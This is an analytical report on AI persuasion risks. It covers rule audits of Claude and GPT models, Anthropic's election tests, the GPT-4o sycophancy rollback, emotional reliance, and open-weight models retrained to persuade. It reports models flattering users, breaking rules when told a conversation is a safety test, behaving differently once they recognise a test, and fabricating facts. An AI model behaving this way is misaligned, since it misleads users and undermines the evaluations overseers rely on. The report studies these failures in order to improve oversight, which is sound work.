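The same response can follow one company's text and violate the other's. An operator privately instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to use sympathetic language when refusing refunds, to keep customers. When a user asked about this, the model disclosed the instructions and explained that an evasive answer would be manipulative. Its response fits Claude's constitution but breaks the Model Spec's confidentiality rule. Three of Sonnet 4.6's eleven Model Spec violations came from conflicts of this kind between the two documents.

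The researchers warned readers not to take their figures at face value. The automated auditor is noisy, and they did not repeat the tests for each rule, to save money. When they tried a different automated method on some of the rules, it found violations that Petri had missed, mostly cases where the model made up facts or figures. Their write-up also gives inconsistent totals. For GPT-5.2 under Claude's constitution, the main table lists 31 confirmed violations and the record of the review lists 22. Such errors are too small to explain the fall from 15% to 2% across Claude models, but they could explain the gap between 2.0% and 2.9%.

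### Anthropic's election tests

Developers run their own conduct tests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test with 600 election prompts. Half are harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. The legitimate prompts matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%).

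The scores were lower when Anthropic simulated influence operations over several turns, following the steps a real campaign might take. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. The drop makes sense because a campaign can split an obviously harmful request, such as "Write 50 fake posts from angry voters", into steps that each look harmless. It can ask for a description of a typical voter, then a sample of how she writes, and then her opinion of a candidate.

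The 94% result is probably more useful for judging the risk, since people running an influence operation have time to break up their requests. It is also harder to interpret, because Anthropic does not give the number of scenarios or describe what the model did in the other 6%. Writing one mild post and planning a network of fake accounts might both count as failures. The test also leaves out the monitoring and further instructions that Anthropic adds once a model is in use.

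In the first version of Anthropic's test of autonomous campaigns, models with safeguards in place refused nearly every task. Anthropic (2026) nevertheless reported in September that people had tried to use Claude for real influence operations between December 2025 and August 2026, and that it had disrupted those operations.

### What a 3% violation rate implies

Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 7 of 238 audit conversations, or about 3%. Suppose a chatbot with that result has 10 million conversations a day. Multiplying the two numbers gives 300,000 violations a day, but that would be right only if ordinary users behaved like the auditor, which was looking for weaknesses. A better estimate has two parts:

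violations = (conversations under pressure × violation rate under pressure) + (other conversations × violation rate without pressure)

The audit supplies only the violation rate under pressure. The other figures in this table are assumptions.

| Conversations under pressure | Violation rate under pressure | Violation rate in the rest | Violations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 1 in 100,000 | About 400 |
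| 1 in 100 | 3% | 1 in 100,000 | About 3,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 1 in 1,000 | About 10,300 |

A model with the same test result could commit 400 violations a day or 10,000. In the last row, nearly all of the violations happen in ordinary conversations, which an adversarial test does not sample. A model that habitually flatters people would fit that row.

The 3% is more informative about people who are trying to make the model misbehave, because they can try again. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). A propagandist may need only one success, since they can copy a good fake article any number of times.

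The overall rate also doesn't show which rules the model is most likely to break. A model would average 3% if it broke every rule 3% of the time, but it would also score 3% if it always broke 6 of the 205 rules under pressure and never broke the others. If one of those six were the rule against manipulation, the model would manipulate people whenever someone pushed it to. The researchers ran too few conversations per rule to tell these two cases apart. The rate itself is also uncertain because it is based on only seven violations, and its 95% range is about 1.4% to 6%.

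### When a model can tell that it is being tested

These tests all assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with real people, an assumption that is getting weaker. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 could distinguish real conversations from simulated ones with 80% accuracy, up from 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal awareness of being tested, its misaligned behaviour rose by about 5%.

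The change in that experiment was small, but it could be large in another model. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and breaks a rule in 1% of them, but breaks it in 11% of the tests it mistakes for real use. Its measured rate would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. If real users applied the same pressure and the model recognised them as real, the rate would be 11%.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things in a supposed experiment that it would otherwise refuse to do. In the audit, one version of GPT-5.2 broke several of its strictest rules because an operator claimed that the conversation was part of a safety evaluation. The prompts in the Attempt to Persuade Eval normally begin by announcing a research study on persuasion. When Kowal and colleagues removed that sentence and another that urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on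 it, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of attempted persuasion on the most harmful statements fell only to 75%, so the announcement explains only a small part of the result.

Testers cannot simply correct for a model's awareness of being tested, because they rarely know which way it has shifted the result. Counting the conversations in which a model mentions a test gives only a minimum for how often it suspects one, since it may not write down its suspicion. The UK AI Security Institute found such mentions in 16.6% of its Sonnet 4.5 transcripts.

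Google DeepMind's design avoids part of the problem by using real people instead of simulated users. A developer could go further and have a judge model look for the eight tactics in a random sample of real conversations, with users' personal details removed. False alarms could easily outnumber real cases, as in the search for influence operations, so people would have to check what the judge flagged. But the study's experts and lay raters could not agree on the difficult cases.

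## Cases that neither kind of rule catches

Harmful influence can escape both safety frameworks and conduct rules. A model may not be persuasive enough to reach any safety framework's threshold and still flatter millions of people, and its developer may have a rule against flattery but nobody who checks whether the model follows it before release.

Five cases show the gaps: a flattering update to ChatGPT, emotional reliance on chatbots, slight shifts in belief among very many people, a downloaded model that someone retrains to persuade, and persuasion by the companies that run the model. For each, a reviewer needs to know which document names the problem, what would trigger action, who checks before release, and what happens next.

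### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

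The problem began in training, when OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

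The update then passed through four kinds of check:

- **Automated tests** covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, but none of the tests that OpenAI ran before a launch tracked sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy.
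- **Safety tests** could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user.

OpenAI launched the update because trial users liked it, despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor test for flattery because it measured approval, and people often approve of being flattered.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The fuller account also shows a failure of decision-making, since the company had a warning before the launch but no rule that required it to wait.

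The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so a conduct rule covered the update, but no test before launch checked whether the model followed it. OpenAI's safety framework did not help either, because it covers a minor update only if the update brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework nine days before the rollout began, but the old category would probably have missed the sycophancy too. It measured how well a model could change people's minds, and a model can agree with everyone without being persuasive.

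After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only rough measures or testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

Later system cards support part of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, three months after the promise, includes results for sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, quotes them. On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The trial result is especially useful because OpenAI's trials in April had no adequate signal for sycophancy.

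OpenAI has also published safety information for updates to existing models, including the card *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Its safety tests used the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, while its capability tests used the highest. Low settings are the right choice when testing for a fault like sycophancy, because the model's ordinary behaviour is what matters.

There is less evidence that flattery alone could stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that can block a model, but these apply before staff can use Astra models widely as coding agents. The card's alignment chapter reports tests of whether the model gets round restrictions or misreports its own work, for example by claiming to have checked code it had not checked, but it reports no test of flattery. In March 2026 OpenAI listed sycophancy among the things it assesses,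 but it does not appear to have published a score at which it would hold back a release.

OpenAI can fairly say that monitoring after release worked, since it reversed the update within five days of starting the rollout. But this flattery was blatant, and a milder version might have stayed in place for months. *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that training against obvious sycophancy can produce flattery that users don't notice.

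A release gate on behaviour would cover this case, and the test would take little work. Suppose the current model flatters the user in 5% of test conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, testers would need about 435 conversations with each version (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.069 ÷ 0.05²). Deciding who may overrule a bad result is harder. If managers could do so whenever users liked the new model, the April update would still have been released.

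### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Emotional reliance is an unhealthy dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company. It is relevant to persuasion because people who depend on a chatbot may find it hard to question its advice. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this was 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so if the share has not changed, about 1.8 million people now show these signs.

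OpenAI and MIT also found that the behaviour was rare and concentrated among a few users. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that the vast majority of the conversations assessed contained no signs of empathy, affection or support. Even among heavy users of the voice mode, only a small group used it mainly in an emotionally expressive way.

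The same collaboration ran a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, according to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary of the work. The researchers varied whether the conversations were personal and whether ChatGPT replied in text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice. The summary concludes that ChatGPT may ease loneliness but increase dependence.

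A trial of this size gives useful information about typical users but little about those at greatest risk. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a random group of 1,000 would contain only one or two people with heightened attachment. Dependence may also take longer than 28 days to develop. A better study would recruit people who already talk to a chatbot for hours a day and follow them for a year.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, notes that families and users have brought several lawsuits, but that little is known so far about how chatbots affect users' beliefs and mental health. It also criticises AI companies for tending to treat the most extreme cases as individual tragedies.

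OpenAI's rules do mention emotional reliance. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions and has some parental controls.

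In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance had not become part of its release process. In October, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of whether the model's answers broke OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment. The August version of ChatGPT's default model passed 50.7% of the time, and the October version passed 97.6% of the time. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts on the wider update.

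Later tests use longer conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card describes simulated users who talk to the model over many turns. In the version of the test for GPT-6 Astra, the conversation develops in response to what the model says, and testers measure the share of its messages that comply with policy. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors.

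In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that such scores measure only whether the model violated the policy. This is a serious limitation. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every night for six months. Every reply is kind, and none discourages him from seeing friends, but he gradually stops phoning his daughter because the chatbot is easier to talk to. The model could score 100% because no single message breaks a rule, and the harm comes from the conversations' combined effect on his life.

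The defence that product testing already covers emotional reliance is partly right. OpenAI checks for it before release, which is more than it did in early 2025, and its protections for teenagers go beyond testing. But its system cards do not give a pass mark for emotional reliance, and a better score does not show that fewer people have become dependent. OpenAI could provide some evidence of that by redoing its estimate, which was 0.15%, every year with the same definition.

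A release gate would catch a model whose messages encourage dependence. Dependence that develops slowly needs long studies first, which makes it a good candidate for a Research Category. If one in 1,000 of those 1.8 million people came to grave harm because of their attachment, that would be 1,800 people, which is near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The rate is only an assumption, but OpenAI created Research Categories for risks whose size it does not yet know.

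A risk tier under the EU Code fits poorly when a lonely person becomes attached to an AI model. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation doesn't cover a single person, and the attachment can form without anyone planning it.

### A slight shift among very many people

Suppose an update leaves a chatbot a little too ready to agree with people who want to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and these assumptions hold:

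1. In a year, 2% of users raise the subject. That is 24 million people.
2. An extra 0.5% of them stop taking the tablets because of the chatbot. That is 120,000 people.
3. One in 100 of those has a stroke or heart attack that the tablets would have prevented. That is 1,200 people.

A plane crash that killed or injured 1,200 people would be investigated for years, but here the victims would be three or four people a day, scattered across the world among the tens of thousands who have a stroke or heart attack each day. If 20% of those who asked would have stopped their tablets anyway, the chatbot would account for only about one in 40 of the decisions to stop. No doctor could tell which patients it had influenced, and most of the patients wouldn't know either.

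None of the rules would clearly respond:

- **OpenAI's safety framework** would not apply, because the model is no more capable than before. The harm would also fall below the severity bar in any one year, though it would reach thousands if someone added up several years.
- **California's law** counts deaths and injuries from a single incident, and there is no single incident.
- **The conduct rules** cover each conversation, but the transcript might contain nothing worse than a sympathetic reply with too mild a warning.
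- **The EU Code's incident reports** depend on the developer learning that its model was involved.

The same arithmetic applies to political beliefs. If a tenth of a popular chatbot's 1.2 billion users discussed some policy with it, and it had the 1-point effect on them that Kalla found for hidden arguments, 1.2 million people would change their answer. They would live in many countries, and few would remember a conversation that changed their mind.

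A developer could look for such an effect in its users, but the study would be huge. To detect a rise from 20% to 20.5% in the share who stop their tablets, it would need about 100,000 people in each group who had raised the subject. If 2% of users raise it in a year, each group would have to start with 5 million users. The company has enough users, since the two groups together would be less than 1% of its 1.2 billion. But it would have to ask people about their health, because thumbs-up ratings would not show who had stopped taking tablets.

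Testing the model's answers is far easier. Suppose the old version supports stopping the tablets in 10% of simulated conversations and the new version in 12%. About 3,800 conversations with each version would probably reveal the difference. The test would show that the model had changed, and in which direction, before anyone was hurt, but it would not show how many patients would act on the advice.

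A model that agrees with everyone might push supporters of a tax towards stronger support and opponents towards stronger opposition. The average opinion could stay the same even though everyone's had changed, so a test that measured only the average would miss the effect. Testers would have to compare the model's answers to users with different starting views.

A chatbot's slant is harder for critics to point out than a newspaper's, because they can read the newspaper's articles but the chatbot's answers are private. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* is right that outsiders know little about how these systems behave across hundreds of millions of users. Ordinary monitoring is also weak here, because it looks for bad conversations, and each conversation with a slight effect would look acceptable. These problems weaken the defence that newspapers, television and search engines have always had slight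 effects on many people and society copes. The defence still has some merit, and users also hear from doctors, relatives and rival chatbots.

The most useful remedy is a check that a new model must pass before release, comparing its answers with the old model's on a few hundred subjects where a slight slant could do damage, such as medicines, debt and elections. A Tracked Category would not help because even a model with ordinary persuasive ability can cause this harm when enough people use it. Under the EU Code, the word "strategic" in the definition of harmful manipulation probably excludes accidental drift in a model's answers. A developer could add such drift to its own list of systemic risks, since damage to public health can qualify, but nothing obliges it to do so.

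### An open-weight model retrained to persuade

Developers sometimes publish a model's weights so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and retrain it. OpenAI has done this with gpt-oss and with gpt-oss-safeguard, which it trained to label content according to a policy the user supplies.

A conduct rule offers little protection once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can train the rule away. Kowal and colleagues did something similar to GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. Training a downloaded model doesn't go through a service where the developer could detect or block it.

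Training can also make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used about 56,000 conversations to train a small open model in this way. At £5 each, that many conversations would cost £280,000, which a political party or a criminal gang could afford. Simulated conversations would be much cheaper, but they might teach the model techniques that don't work on people.

Publishing a model's weights can bring it under OpenAI's framework, even if OpenAI has already assessed the model. Testers should then try what an attacker could try, including retraining the model. This rule is sensible, but it applies only to tests of the Tracked Categories. Under the framework, OpenAI therefore needed to consider how a retrained gpt-oss could help someone build a biological weapon, but not how persuasive the model could become.

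For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI describes "baseline safety evaluations" that compare the new models with the gpt-oss models they came from. This comparison can show that the new models, as released, are no less safe than the old ones, but it gives little information about either after hostile retraining. OpenAI may have tested persuasion voluntarily, but its framework would not have required it to act on the result.

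Once OpenAI releases a model's weights, it can't recall them or close the accounts of people who misuse them. Social media companies can still remove fake accounts, and police can still investigate fraud, but they would have to do so without the developer's records, which investigators rely on when a campaign uses ChatGPT.

The strongest defence is that persuasive open models already exist, so one more adds little risk. OpenAI's framework has a rule for this kind of argument in its Tracked Categories. The company may relax its safeguards if another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If this rule covered persuasion,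 OpenAI would have to measure how persuasive its model and the existing ones become after retraining. Without those measurements, the defence is untested, though it may be correct.

Open-weight release is the case that most needs a capability threshold. If persuasion were a Tracked Category, OpenAI would retrain the model to persuade, test it on volunteers and withhold the weights if it proved too persuasive. Making persuasion a Research Category would help to develop the test but would not stop the release. A release gate on behaviour would be almost useless, because a well-behaved model could pass it and be retrained to behave badly a week later.

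An EU tier could serve the same purpose as a Tracked Category if it covered the model after retraining. But the Code applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, so it may not cover a smaller open model. A propagandist could also choose a model from a company, such as Meta, that did not sign the Code.

### Persuasion by the operator or the developer

An operator can use a model to steer its customers, as in the earlier example of the mattress shop. The developer can change the answers that a billion people receive by editing the model's standing instructions or changing what training rewards.

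OpenAI has promised not to use system messages to slant ChatGPT's answers. It also says in its Model Spec that it intends to optimise answers for the benefit of users, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

These commitments matter most for advertising. An advertisement in a labelled box doesn't change the answer beside it, and users can discount the advertisement as they would on any website. But if a mattress company pays for the assistant to recommend its products, the recommendation looks like impartial advice. OpenAI's commitment on revenue rules out optimising answers in this way.

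But the commitments are mainly about intentions, and the GPT-4o update showed that a model's behavior can drift without anyone intending it. OpenAI added users' ratings to its training to improve the model, but the change helped make it sycophantic. Suppose a company that earns money from advertising rewards its model for longer conversations, believing that people stay when they find the answers useful. The model might learn to end each answer with a hook that keeps lonely users talking, even though the company never tried to make it do this.

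The total loss could be large even if each user lost little. Suppose 5% of 1.2 billion users, or 60 million people, ask for a product recommendation each month, and a slight slant towards sponsors leads 2% of them to spend $10 more than they needed to. Those 1.2 million people would lose $12 million a month, or $144 million a year. The products they bought work, so they have no reason to complain.

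Safety frameworks are not designed to catch a developer that instructs its own model to favour a sponsor. OpenAI's framework divides its main safeguards into those against malicious users and those against misaligned models. The developer in this case is not a malicious user of someone else's system, and the model is doing what it was told. Before release, only the developer's employees are in a position to check for such instructions, and the developer stands to gain from them.

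Consumer law is the best defence here. Many countries prohibit false claims and require companies to label advertisements, so a regulator could act against an assistant that lied about a price or hid a payment. Article 5 of the AI Act would probably not help, because $10 is unlikely to count as significant harm. Consumer law is weaker when the assistant's statements are true but slanted. If the assistant always describes the sponsor's mattress first and in most detail, a regulator would need to know how it answered before the sponsor paid.

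Competition gives companies another reason to avoid slanting an assistant's answers, because users who discover a hidden slant may leave. This deterrent works only if users can discover the slant. An outside researcher could look for one by asking an assistant the same shopping questions thousands of times before and after an advertising deal and comparing the answers. But OpenAI's limits on outside testing might deter the researcher, and the comparison would miss any slant that depended on a user's history.

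For operators, a developer could run a similar comparison itself, with and without the operator's instructions, and close the account if the assistant deceived people. For the developer's own conduct, none of the four remedies is enough:

- **A Tracked Category or a Research Category** would add little, because the slant does not require unusual persuasive power.
- **A release gate** would have the right test, but the company would be judging itself on a matter that affects its income.
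- **An EU tier** would bring the AI Office in. The Office could ask about gaps between the model specification and the model's behaviour. A specification does not reveal everything that training rewards, however, and the tier would measure the model's power more than the company's use of it.

A behaviour test would catch this case if an independent auditor ran it on the finished product, including its standing instructions and advertisements. The auditor would also need to know whether any training signal rises with revenue or the time users spend on the product.

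### The cases and the remedies compared

The answers for OpenAI, whose documents cover the most ground here, are as follows.

| | Which document names it? | What would set off action? | Who checks before release? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flattering update** | Model Spec, as a default | A bad test result or testers' concerns, with no published limit | OpenAI's testers | A delay, if OpenAI keeps its promise of May 2025; otherwise a rollback |
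| **Emotional reliance** | OpenAI's safety policies | Messages that break the policy, with no published limit | OpenAI's testers, using simulated users | More training, and product limits for teenagers |
| **Slight shift among many** | None directly | Probably nothing, unless someone compares versions | Nobody has a clear duty to | Nothing, unless OpenAI notices |
| **Retrained open-weight model** | The EU Code, if it covers the model | A manipulation tier, which OpenAI's public document lacks | Nobody, under the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI cannot recall the model; others must deal with its users |
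| **Operator's persuasion** | Model Spec and usage policies | A complaint or a suspicious pattern of use | The operator | OpenAI can close the account |
| **Developer's own persuasion** | Model Spec commitments | A leak, an outside test or a legal investigation | OpenAI itself | Public criticism or legal action |

The remedies differ in which cases they would reach.

| | Tracked Category | Research Category | Release gate on behaviour | EU manipulation tier |
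|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flattering update** | No | Little help | Yes | No |
| **Emotional reliance** | No | Yes, for slow effects | Yes, for messages that encourage it | Unlikely |
| **Slight shift among many** | No | Could help to develop tests | Yes, if it compares versions | Unlikely |
| **Retrained open-weight model** | Yes, if testers retrain the model | Helps to develop the test | No | Yes, for models the Code covers |
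| **Operator's persuasion** | No | No | Partly, if tests include operators' instructions | Partly |
| **Developer's own persuasion** | No | No | Only with an independent auditor | Partly |

Restoring the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in April 2025 would address only one of these cases, the open-weight model. That case matters because nobody can undo a release of weights. But most of the others don't require an exceptionally skilled model, and a behaviour gate would do more about them with modest effort.

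OpenAI has already promised such a gate but still needs to make it hard to ignore. Before testing begins, the company could publish a limit for each behaviour, for example that a new model may flatter users at most 2 percentage points more often than the current one. It could give the Safety Advisory Group the results and require a written reason for any launch that exceeds a limit. Testers' impressions would also need to reach the group, since they were the only warning OpenAI had in April 2025.

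Such a gate would sometimes delay a good model, because warmth and flattery are hard to tell apart. A strict limit might push developers towards models that are cold or needlessly critical. Testers could reduce that risk by also counting conversations in which a user deserves praise but does not get it.
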